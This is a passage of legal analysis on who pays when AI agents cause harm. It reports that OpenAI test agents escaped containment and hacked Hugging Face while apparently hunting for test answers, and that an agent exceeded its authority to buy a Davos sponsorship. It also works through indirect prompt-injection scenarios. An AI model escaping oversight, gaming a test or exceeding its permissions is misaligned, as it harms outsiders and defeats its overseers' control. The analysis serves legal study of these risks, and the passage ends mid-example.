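Product liability requires that someone has supplied a product, so it is hard to apply when a company's agents do damage before anyone can buy them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the court filing summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

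No outsider had planted instructions for these agents. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The three lawsuits that followed therefore do not concern indirect prompt injection, but they raise the question of what care a developer owes to strangers whom its agents harm. Many people harmed by an injected agent will also be strangers to its developer, with no contract and no product of their own to complain about.

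### Three suits for court orders

All three suits are in San Francisco Superior Court, and none of them asks for damages.

| | First suit | Second suit | Third suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed in 2026 | 29 September | 12 November | 16 November |
| Plaintiff | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit | Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen | California's attorney general, Rob Bonta |
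| Defendants | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies | OpenAI |
| Legal basis | Unfair Competition Law, relying on the state's hacking statute | Unfair Competition Law | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance |
| Remedy sought | Orders against unauthorised access and unfair practices | An order freezing development of the most advanced models | Orders to change OpenAI's practices, civil penalties, restitution and surrender of profits |

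California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A claimant can use it to enforce other laws, but a private claimant can obtain only court orders and the return of money, not damages.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission, took or used data, and introduced harmful code. LASST also relies on a new California law that stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that normally keep its models from dangerous hacking. According to the complaint, the agents first accessed the internet no later than 26 May and took over an internal software tool on 26 June. OpenAI allegedly took that tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later,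 shortly before the attack on Hugging Face.

The word "knowingly" may be the suit's weak point. LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. If a court believes that, LASST will have to prove that OpenAI deliberately avoided finding out, which is much harder than proving that it should have known.

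LASST must also show that it itself lost money or property. It says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about staff time in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), as long as the work was not preparation for the lawsuit. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", had not. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

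Whitmer is also one of the lawyers in the November suit, which is far more ambitious. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they do not fully understand or control. Besides the Hugging Face attack, it cites an OpenAI agent's access to an Australian health database and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the companies' warnings, including a statement in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. No defendant had responded by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

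A judge may hesitate to halt an industry on the basis of a general law about business practices. California's suit asks for less and makes more detailed allegations. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and obstructing the state's investigation. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but told the state there had been more than 80.

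The penalties may be small. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so each defendant would owe $200,000 if a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations. The total would be far larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. The nuisance claim, which concerns interference with rights the public shares, could cost more. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court partly upheld an order requiring three companies to pay into a fund for removing lead paint from homes, because they or their predecessors had promoted the paint.

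OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said California's suit seems to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the Hugging Face hack. There is no public sign of a ruling in any of the three suits.

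### Duty and breach

None of the three suits is a negligence claim, though much of California's complaint reads like one. Florida pleaded negligence and asked for damages when it sued OpenAI in June, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), but that suit concerns ChatGPT. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty, that OpenAI breached that duty, and that the breach caused it damage.

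People whose activities create a risk of physical harm generally owe reasonable care to anyone they might foreseeably injure, including strangers. The duty is much narrower when the harm is only financial. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses recover income they lost to a huge gas leak nearby, because the leak had not damaged their property. Hugging Face might have the same difficulty recovering the cost of its investigation. If it could prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, it would probably do better under the hacking statute, which lets a computer's owner recover the reasonable cost of checking for damage.

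In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that courts should widen the duty and hold developers liable for economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. The Hugging Face attack fits that description well. An injected agent is a less obvious case, because an agent that pays a false invoice is more like a deceived employee than a thief.

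To decide whether a defendant breached its duty, courts often weigh precautions against risk. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of a precaution, $P$ is the probability of the harm without it, and $L$ is the size of the loss. Suppose a company's agent reads 50,000 emails from outsiders a year, one in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, and the agent obeys 0.5% of those. The company can then expect 0.025 successful attacks a year, or one every 40 years. If each would cost somebody $400,000, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. An approval step that costs $3,000 a year and stops nearly every attack would be worth having, so leaving it out would be negligent. A monitoring service that costs $60,000 would not be required.

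The share of emails containing planted instructions is a guess here, since searches of public web pages do not measure it, and juries rarely do such calculations. Still, the formula shows why a low attack success rate does not excuse a company that gives an agent the power to do great damage, and why it is hard for a defendant to justify leaving out a cheap precaution.

Plaintiffs would allege that OpenAI breached its duty by failing to contain and monitor the agents. OpenAI could plausibly argue that it had to switch off the filters to find out what the models could do. That would justify testing without filters, but it would also make isolating the test environment more important. OpenAI would then need a good explanation for resuming testing after two days.

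Pusateri's point that every major lab has the same problem would help OpenAI only partly. Industry practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although few tugs carried radios at the time. Likewise, a company whose assistant sends money without asking could not defend itself simply by showing that its competitors' agents do the same.

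### Foreseeability and cause

In its complaint, California calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, so it would not matter that nobody predicted which company the agents would attack.

The claimant must also show that the harm would probably not have happened if the defendant had taken proper care. This looks fairly easy to show in the Hugging Face case, because the agents could not have attacked anyone online without internet access.

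Causation is harder to prove in an injection case because the attacker can try again. Anthropic's stronger coding test suggests that filters would probably have stopped a single attack on Claude Fable 5.1. But 12.80% of attempts succeeded with the filters on, so if attempts are independent, an attacker who makes six has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. An assistant maker that had left out the filters could therefore argue that a persistent criminal would have succeeded anyway. The claimant could reply that each blocked attempt would have given the maker or the deployer a chance to notice the attack and stop it. This assumes somebody was watching for blocked attempts, so the claimant would want to see the company's monitoring records.

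### When a criminal stands between

OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI cannot blame the attack on a third party. In an injection case, however, an outsider's deliberate act comes between the company's carelessness and the harm. The defendant will call that act a superseding cause, a later event so independent or unexpected that the law no longer holds the earlier wrongdoer responsible.

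Courts once treated most deliberate crimes this way, but the modern rule has an exception. Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a crime does not end the defendant's liability if the likelihood of that crime was what made the defendant's conduct negligent. A security firm that forgets to lock a warehouse cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar, because the lock was meant to keep burglars out.

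The Pennsylvania Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a data breach in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Criminals had stolen data on about 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a hospital group, and used some of it to file false tax returns. The employees alleged that UPMC had required them to provide the data and then stored it on an internet-connected system without adequate encryption, firewalls or authentication. The court held that UPMC owed them a duty of reasonable care, and that the thieves' crime did not remove this duty because such a crime was a foreseeable result of storing the data that way. It also allowed the employees to claim for purely financial losses, which courts in many states would not allow. The court decided only whether the case could go ahead, not whether UPMC had been negligent.

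*Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999) had the opposite outcome. The owner of the World Trade Center sued the makers of fertiliser products that terrorists had allegedly used in the 1993 truck bomb, arguing that the companies could have made the products harder to turn into explosives. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit, holding that the manufacturers had no duty to prevent such an attack and that the terrorists' actions broke the chain of causation. The terrorists had combined ordinary, lawful products with other ingredients to make something very different.

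Most defendants in injection cases fall somewhere between the hospital group, which held something criminals wanted and was responsible for keeping them away from it, and the fertiliser makers, which sold an ingredient and had no control over what happened next.

- **Deployers** who give an agent both strangers' text and valuable access are close to the hospital group. Cline's issue-sorting bot is a good example. The reason to restrict the bot was that a stranger might try to command it, and Khan had warned Cline of exactly that.
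- **Tool authors** are in a similar position when they leave out a security check. The Git server's repository setting existed to keep requests inside one folder, so an attacker who reached other folders would have caused the very harm the setting was meant to prevent. The author of a sound mail program, which an agent uses to send a stolen file, looks more like a fertiliser maker.
- **Assistant makers** choose which actions need approval, and they know that their agents read outside text. They would struggle to argue that an attack through that text was unexpected.
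- **Model developers** have the best argument based on *Arcadian*, particularly if they sell only access to a model and don't know what tools a customer will add. But an attacker doesn't have to turn the model into something else, because it obeys the planted instruction just as the developer supplied it. Developers also train their models to resist such instructions, which makes it hard to say that attacks are none of their concern.

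A second crime can take the harm outside the original risk. Suppose the apartment hunter's agent gives her phone number to the owner of a listing, who uses it to trick her out of her savings. Fraud is an obvious danger of leaking personal details, so the carelessness that let the agent send the number would probably still count as a legal cause of her loss. If the owner instead sells the number to someone who uses it to find and assault her, a court might well find the assault too remote from that carelessness.

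### If reasonable care is not enough

Under negligence law, the victim bears the loss when everyone took reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger that agents pose to third parties. The question applies to injection because nobody has built a model that resists every attack. A developer could train its model well, install good filters and warn its customers, and its agent could still wipe a stranger's files.

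The gap may be smaller than it looks, because reasonable care includes limiting the agent's powers. A careful deployer would not let an agent that reads strangers' email delete the only copy of the company's customer records. Some losses would remain when the dangerous action is part of the agent's job.

Ramakrishnan still prefers negligence to strict liability for the most capable models, partly because it takes account of the benefits that risky activities bring to other people. But he would make negligence easier to prove. If a model's behaviour closely resembles an intentional wrong or a crime, or clearly falls short of the safety people may legitimately expect, the case could go to a jury without further proof of what the developer did wrong. The second condition would help victims of injection. Someone whose files an agent deleted while summarising a web page could rely on the deletion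 itself, without having to find a mistake in the model's training.

That would ease a serious practical problem, which is that the company holds most of the evidence of any carelessness. But it could make a developer pay for an attack that no reasonable training would have stopped, unless the developer could persuade the jury that it had been careful. For such a developer, the result might be close to strict liability.

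Ramakrishnan also warns that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A company that studies how often strangers can hijack its agents creates evidence that the harm was foreseeable. California's allegation that OpenAI disclosed 27 of 80 incidents, if true, is consistent with his concern, though it doesn't show why OpenAI withheld the others. He concludes that lawsuits alone are not enough, and that government bodies or independent experts need the power to check developers' safety work before harm occurs.

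### No ruling on injection, and a push in the Senate

No court appears to have ruled yet on who must pay for harm from indirect prompt injection. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in September that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. Few victims have come forward, and most known losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. The first ruling may well come in an ordinary data-breach case in which the thief got in through an injected agent. Courts already know how to handle such claims, and customers whose data leaked would not need to prove that an agent is a product.

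Some US senators do not want to wait for the courts. On 30 September, members of both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when somebody misuses those models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. The bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy takes this approach, while the other Senate draft relies on a duty of care.

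User liability needs particular care in injection cases, because someone whose assistant obeys a hidden instruction and attacks a company's computers is both the agent's operator and one of the attacker's victims. Existing hacking laws generally protect that user by punishing people only for what they do knowingly or intentionally. A law that dropped this requirement could make a private person liable for a weakness that the model's developer cannot fix. Civil liability limited to careless operators would be easier to justify, since it would give a company like Cline a reason to restrict its bot without threatening everyone who asks an assistant to read a web page.

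## California's AB 316 and the division of fault

The nonprofit LASST's suit over the Hugging Face attack relies on AB 316, a California statute that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025). The statute removes one defense for companies whose AI causes harm. Courts still divide the loss among everyone who helped cause it, including a careless victim, under rules that predate AI.

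### What AB 316 forbids

Under California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

No defendant is known to have won by arguing that an AI was responsible for its own actions before the legislature banned that argument. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) cites only one attempt, a Canadian case in which the argument failed. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

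The word "used" makes the statute broad. It covers model developers, assistant makers and deployers, and apparently also a private person who asks an assistant to summarise a page. It applies less clearly to tool authors, because it defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and an ordinary Git server doesn't do that. A hobbyist who wrote only the server could therefore argue that the model acted on its own, though this would be a weak defence against a complaint that the server lacked a basic check. Anthropic could not make that argument if the model calling its server was Claude.

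AB 316 probably helps victims of injection less than it helps people harmed by agents that nobody had hijacked, such as OpenAI's. An injected agent follows an attacker's instructions, so the defendant will want to blame the attacker. The statute allows this because defendants can still raise any other affirmative defence and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

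Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that an earlier draft would exclude this kind of evidence. Senate amendments on 2 September 2025 then clarified the bill's effect on other defences, according to a California Legislature floor analysis. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the resulting ban "narrow but targeted". Even the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill did not make a claimant's case easier to prove.

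The banned defence is hard to distinguish from the evidence that is still permitted. In California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), part of the case for the bill is that AI can behave in ways its developers and deployers cannot foresee, yet a defendant may still present evidence that it could not have foreseen the harm. The most sensible reading is that a company may not blame the AI instead of itself, but may show what it could reasonably have known. For example, a deployer could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose to delete the files, but it could argue that the instruction was hidden in a supplier's invoice, where no careful business would have expected it.

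Under the same reading, a jury could not assign 40% of the fault to Claude and leave that part of the loss unpaid. Whatever the model did, the jury would have to assign that share to a person or company, or to nobody.

### When the claimant was careless too

California's Civil Code holds people liable for harm they carelessly cause, "except so far as" the injured person carelessly brought it on himself. For about a century, the state's courts read that exception to mean that a claimant who was partly at fault could recover nothing. In *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), California's Supreme Court replaced that rule with pure comparative fault, which reduces a claimant's recovery by his share of the fault, however large. The court extended comparative fault to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978).

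Suppose a deployer loses $100,000 when a planted instruction makes its agent delete files. A court puts 55% of the fault on the deployer, 30% on the tool author and 15% on the model developer, and leaves the attacker out of the calculation. Assume the claim survives every other defence, including the economic loss rule.

| Rule | Where it applies | What the deployer recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and, with exceptions, Washington, DC | Nothing |
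| Pure comparative fault | About ten states, including California and New York | $45,000 |
| Modified comparative fault | Most other states | Nothing |
| Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945 | England | 45% of the loss, if the judge saw the shares the same way |

Under contributory negligence, the deployer would recover nothing even if it were only 5% at fault. It could not avoid this rule by claiming strict product liability in North Carolina or Virginia, because neither state recognises such claims.

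Modified comparative fault works like the pure version until the claimant's share of fault reaches a threshold, which has two versions. In Georgia, a claimant who is 50% or more at fault recovers nothing. In Texas, a claimant recovers nothing only if it is more than 50% at fault, which lawyers call the 51% rule. The two rules differ only when fault is split evenly, but a jury that cannot decide whom to blame may well choose an even split. The deployer would then recover $50,000 in Texas and nothing in Georgia. At 51% fault, it would recover nothing in either state.

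Cases about agents often have several defendants. Most states with a fault threshold compare the claimant's fault with the defendants' combined fault, but Wisconsin compares it with each defendant's fault separately. Suppose a deployer sues over a $100,000 loss and is 40% at fault, while a tool author is 35% at fault and a model developer 25%. The deployer would recover $60,000 in most of these states, but nothing in Wisconsin, because it was more at fault than either defendant alone.

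England has no threshold. The 1945 Act lets the judge reduce the damages by whatever is "just and equitable" given the claimant's share in the responsibility. Judges consider how much each side's conduct contributed to the damage and how blameworthy it was. In *Fitzgerald v Lane* (1989), in which two drivers had hit the same careless pedestrian, the House of Lords held that a court must first weigh the claimant's conduct against that of all the defendants together, and then divide the rest among the defendants. A deployer's share of the responsibility in England therefore should not shrink merely because it has sued more companies.

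### The share of an attacker nobody can find

An innocent victim's damages are not reduced for fault, but the attacker is often missing. Suppose, as a second example, that a business's AI agent leaks a customer's account details and the customer loses $100,000. The court assigns 50% of the fault to the attacker, 30% to the business that deployed the agent, 15% to the tool author and 5% to the model developer.

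| Party | Several liability | Several liability, attacker given no share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Owes $50,000, which nobody can collect | No share |
| Deployer | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Tool author | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Model developer | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| **Customer receives** | **$50,000** | **$100,000** |

Under joint and several liability, the customer could collect the whole $100,000 from any of the three companies, whether or not the attacker was assigned a share of the fault. The customer would probably pursue the company with the most money, which may be the model developer. A developer that paid the full amount could recover $30,000 from the deployer and $15,000 from the tool author, but would still bear $55,000 for 5% of the fault. Some states divide an uncollectable share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault, which would reduce the developer's total to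 $10,000.

Under Proposition 51, which California voters passed in 1986, each defendant is liable only for its own share of non-economic harm, such as pain and distress, but defendants remain jointly liable for economic loss. Most losses from injected agents are economic, so the customer could probably recover the full amount from any one liable company. This greatly weakens AB 316's exception for other people's fault. A company may still present evidence that the attacker or the deployer was mostly to blame, but unless it escapes liability altogether, that evidence mainly affects how the companies divide the loss among themselves.

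States that rely on several liability have to decide whether a jury can assign a share of the fault to someone who committed a deliberate crime. Texas lets a defendant designate an unknown criminal as a responsible third party in some circumstances, so the jury can assign fault to someone who hasn't been identified. In *Couch v. Red Roof Inns* (2012), Georgia's Supreme Court held that a jury could assign a share to the person who attacked a motel guest. Florida's Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), after a man was shot in a shop's car park, but the state's legislature changed the rule for property owners in 2023.

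A defendant can argue that the attacker should be assigned a share of the fault, because a tool author who forgot one check is far less blameworthy than the thief who exploited it and should not have to pay for both. But jurors comparing a careless company with a thief may put 90% of the fault on the thief, and the company would then pay least when the crime it failed to prevent was worst. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a defendant who failed to guard against the specific risk of an intentional wrong is therefore liable for the wrongdoer's share too. This rule is harshest on a model developer that sold access to a model and had no say in what the model could reach. The EU's directive avoids the problem in claims against manufacturers, because Article 13 does not let them reduce their liability to the victim by blaming a third party.

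Assigning a share of fault to the attacker can even save a careless claimant's case. If the court gives the attacker half of the total in the earlier example, where the deployer was 55% at fault, the other shares halve, to 27.5% for the deployer, 15% for the tool author and 7.5% for the developer.

| Rule, with several liability | Attacker left out | Attacker given 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $45,000 | $22,500 |
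| Modified comparative fault | Nothing | $22,500 |
| Contributory negligence | Nothing | Nothing |

This deployer would want the attacker left out of the fault calculation in a state with pure comparative fault, but included in a state with a fault threshold, because including the attacker brings the deployer's own share below the threshold. The companies it is suing would want the opposite in each state.

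### What counts as the claimant's carelessness

These percentages depend on what a court counts as fault. Carelessness counts only if it contributed to the loss. If a business gives its agent access to an entire mailbox and an attacker steals from the mailbox, the broad permission helped cause the theft. If the attacker uses only the agent's web browser, the mailbox access is irrelevant, even if granting it was unwise.

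Broad permissions are the easiest kind of fault to prove, because the settings are usually on record. A court should still ask who chose them. A deployer that switches on a risky option, as Cline did, can be asked to justify that decision, while one that accepts the maker's default has mostly trusted the maker to choose sensibly. The deployer's expertise also matters. A software company will find it harder than a dentist's practice to explain why an agent that sorts messages could also run commands.

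Ignoring a warning is a more serious fault when the warning was specific and timely. A deployer that kept using its agent after someone reported a weakness in it would be more at fault than one that overlooked a general warning.

The English seat belt case *Froom v Butcher* (1976) is a useful model for missed updates. The Court of Appeal suggested reducing an unbelted passenger's damages by 25% if a belt would have prevented the injury altogether, by 15% if it would have made the injury considerably less severe, and not at all if it would have made no difference. The deployer's lawyers should similarly ask what the missing update would have done. Anyone who skipped the September 2025 version of Anthropic's Git server and then lost files through the ignored boundary could argue that the update would not have helped, because that version still had the flaw.

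A business may also have good reason not to install an update on the day it appears, because updates can break things. Waiting a few days to test one is usually reasonable, but a delay of three months after a clear security notice is much harder to defend.

Routine approval is the least certain of the four, because even ordinarily careful people stop reading after many harmless requests. Many cases will probably depend on what the approval screen displayed, since a user who approved "run the next step" could hardly have known what would happen. In a business, an employee's careless click will usually count as the employer's fault. An employer that told its staff to approve everything to speed up work would have little defence.

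A separate rule, mitigation, covers carelessness after the attack. Once a claimant knows about a loss, it must take reasonable steps to limit it, and it cannot recover the part it could have avoided. A deployer that learns on Monday that a stranger controls its agent, but leaves the agent running until Thursday, may recover little beyond Monday's losses. Mitigation removes an identifiable part of the loss, whereas comparative fault takes a percentage of all of it. Some courts now use percentages for both.

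### Delta v. CrowdStrike

A large dispute between an airline and its security supplier shows how both sides might argue over an injected agent, although the dispute involved neither AI nor an attacker.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to its Falcon software, which crashed Windows computers around the world, including 37,000 at Delta Air Lines, according to TechTarget. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. ASIS International reports that Delta estimated the cancellations affected 1.3 million people. Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court that October for more than $500 million in losses.

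CrowdStrike filed its own suit the same day, asking a federal court to declare that it had not caused the harm Delta claimed. CRN's *CrowdStrike Sues Delta* reports that the company alleged it had sent out a fix within hours and that other major airlines were running almost normally by 20 July. CrowdStrike blamed Delta's slower recovery on its outdated systems and its refusal of help from CrowdStrike and Microsoft. It also alleged that Delta had thousands of compromised passwords.

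Some of these allegations help CrowdStrike more than others. If Delta refused help, that bears directly on how long the disruption lasted. The passwords may make Delta look careless, but they matter only if they delayed its recovery. The comparison with other airlines is good evidence that a faster recovery was possible, but airlines' systems differ, so it doesn't show that Delta's slower recovery was unreasonable.

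Because of Georgia's threshold, Delta's recovery can depend on whether its conduct is treated as a failure to mitigate or as fault for the loss. Suppose $200 million of a $500 million loss came after the date by which a careful airline would have recovered. If Delta failed to mitigate, its damages would fall by that $200 million, to $300 million. If a jury instead found Delta 50% responsible for the whole loss, Delta would recover nothing on the claims to which the threshold applies.

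Delta says it had chosen not to receive automatic updates and that CrowdStrike installed this one anyway. On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta pursue a claim of computer trespass on that basis, along with a claim of gross negligence, a much more serious lack of care than ordinary negligence. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that she noted a public statement by CrowdStrike's president that the company did something "horribly wrong". She narrowed the fraud claim, and Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim.

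News reports disagreed about who had won. Reuters ran the headline *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025), while Transportation Today ran *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. The Reuters headline better reflects the practical effect, because the surviving claims, gross negligence and trespass, are the ones that could let Delta recover more than its contract allows.

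The case has not reached trial, and nobody has decided whether Delta was at fault. The two sides were still gathering evidence when CrowdStrike filed its report for the quarter to 30 April 2026, and no later ruling is publicly known. The US government has closed its investigation of the airline's breakdown, according to the headline of iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*, but that does not settle Delta's share of the blame in a private lawsuit.

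### How contracts move the loss

CrowdStrike says its contract with Delta limits its liability to twice the fees and excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. Its lawyer expects any award to stay in the "single-digit-millions of dollars", less than 2% of what Delta wants. If a court enforces the cap, Delta's share of the fault for the July 2024 losses will hardly affect the award.

Delta alleges gross negligence because courts in Georgia and many other states generally refuse to let a contract excuse it. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot even limit damages for wilful injury. In England, a company that limits its liability for negligence, or relies on its own standard terms to limit liability for breach of contract, must usually show that the limit is reasonable.

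A contractual cap on liability can undo a favourable division of fault for a small deployer. In the first illustration, the model developer owes $15,000 under pure comparative fault. If the deployer pays $1,200 a year for the model and the contract caps liability at twice the annual fees, the developer owes only $2,400. With the tool author's $30,000, the deployer would receive $32,400 instead of $45,000. If the tool is free, its open-source licence probably disclaims liability too, and if a court enforced the disclaimer, the deployer would receive only the developer's $2,400. AB 316 would not help, because a contractual limit is a different defence from the one it bans.

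A contract can also improve a careless customer's position. In England, the 1945 Act reduces damages for breach of contract only where the defendant would also have been liable for negligence under a matching duty of care (*Vesta v Butcher*, 1989). If an assistant maker promises outright that its agent will never send money without approval, and the agent does, a business customer could recover full damages even if it had chosen its settings carelessly. Few suppliers are likely to promise this, because nobody can fully secure the model.

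An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover another's losses or liabilities. Suppose that in the second illustration the deployer had promised to indemnify the model developer against claims arising from the deployer's use of the model. The customer collects $100,000 from the developer under joint and several liability, and the developer seeks reimbursement from the deployer. The deployer bears up to $100,000 instead of $30,000, less whatever it can recover from the tool author. It might still avoid paying for the developer's own 5%, since many US courts require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence. The indemnity doesn't reduce what the customer can claim, because the customer never signed the contract.

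Suppliers can also indemnify their customers, but these indemnities are often narrow. CrowdStrike reports that its customer contracts generally cover claims that its products infringe intellectual property. Such a clause would not help an airline whose passengers sue over cancelled flights, as some of Delta's did. A business buying an agent should check whether an indemnity covers harm from planted instructions, and whether it still applies if the business has changed the agent's permissions.

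The value of the promise also depends on how much the company behind it can pay. A three-person firm doesn't have the money to indemnify a bank against everything its calendar tool might do, so the bank will probably want proof of insurance. CrowdStrike expects its insurers to cover all of the settlements it has offered to certain customers. A tool author without such insurance could go bankrupt, leaving the loss with the business it had promised to indemnify.

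## Proposals for dividing liability among those who build and use agents

Before a court can divide a loss by percentage, it has to decide whose conduct led the agent to act as it did. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes that courts identify the step at which the agent departed from its user's task, and then ask who should have prevented that step. Other scholars would apply ordinary negligence, treat the user as the agent's employer, or compensate victims regardless of fault.

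### Neither the user nor the developer alone

Yao describes two usual answers to who is responsible when an AI system causes harm, and rejects both. One treats the AI as a tool and holds the user responsible for everything it does, while the other treats its output as a product and says the company that built it should pay. Yao objects that an agent works through many steps, and the harmful step may be one the user never chose and the developer never specifically foresaw.

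One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Heyneman had authorised the agent to seek access to Davos but not to buy a sponsorship. But if he had knowingly let it spend his money at its own discretion, he would deserve some of the blame.

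Yao's method draws on philosopher Michael Bratman's account of what it takes for two people to act together. Both must intend the joint activity, fit their plans together, respond to each other and stay committed, and both must know that these conditions hold. Yao doesn't think an agent can do any of this. But agents imitate a partner well enough that people trust them and stop checking, and harm tends to occur when the imitation fails.

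Yao sorts interactions by who was planning what, and matches each type with an existing legal rule.

| Interaction | How to recognise it | Existing rule | Who would usually pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The person controls each step | Product defects and warnings | The maker of a defective tool |
| Agent pursues the person's goal | The person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | Control test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
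| Person follows the agent's advice | The agent recommends and the person acts | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | A developer that hid the uncertainty, or a person who ignored clear warnings |
| Autonomous drift | The agent pursues a goal nobody gave it | "Frolic and detour", then strict product liability | The developer |

Under the control test, someone who dictates how a worker does a job is an employer and is liable for the worker's wrongs, while someone who only orders a result is generally not liable for a contractor's methods. The "frolic and detour" rule limits an employer's liability. An employer is liable for wrongs a delivery driver commits on a short detour, but not for those committed on a trip for the driver's own business.

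These comparisons are a better argument for why the user might escape liability than for why the developer should pay. When a human contractor causes harm, the victim can sue the contractor. Nobody can sue an agent, so Yao passes its liability to the developer. That step needs separate support, either from the developer's own negligence or from a ruling that the agent is a product. US courts have not settled whether agents are products.

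To classify a harmful step, Yao would have the court check the agent's log for four things:

- whether the user set an overall goal
- whether a chain of subgoals or tool calls connects that goal to the harmful step
- whether the step was within the agent's stated abilities and permissions
- whether the step was high-risk, for example because it was irreversible or affected other people, and the agent took it without asking

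The agent chose a bad means to the user's goal if the chain is intact, but had taken up a new goal, which is drift, if the chain is broken. In either case, a high-risk step creates a duty to ask for confirmation.

### A planted instruction, step by step

Yao does not discuss prompt injection, so the following case extends the framework beyond the paper's own examples.

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an assistant to summarise a web page about tax deadlines. A stranger, whom nobody can find, has hidden in the page an instruction to delete financial records. The bookkeeper had restricted the assistant's file tool to one folder, but the tool ignores that setting, as Anthropic's Git server once did, and erases a client's records in another folder. The client, who has never used an agent, spends $20,000 rebuilding them.

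1. **The request.** The bookkeeper set an innocent goal and did nothing unusual.
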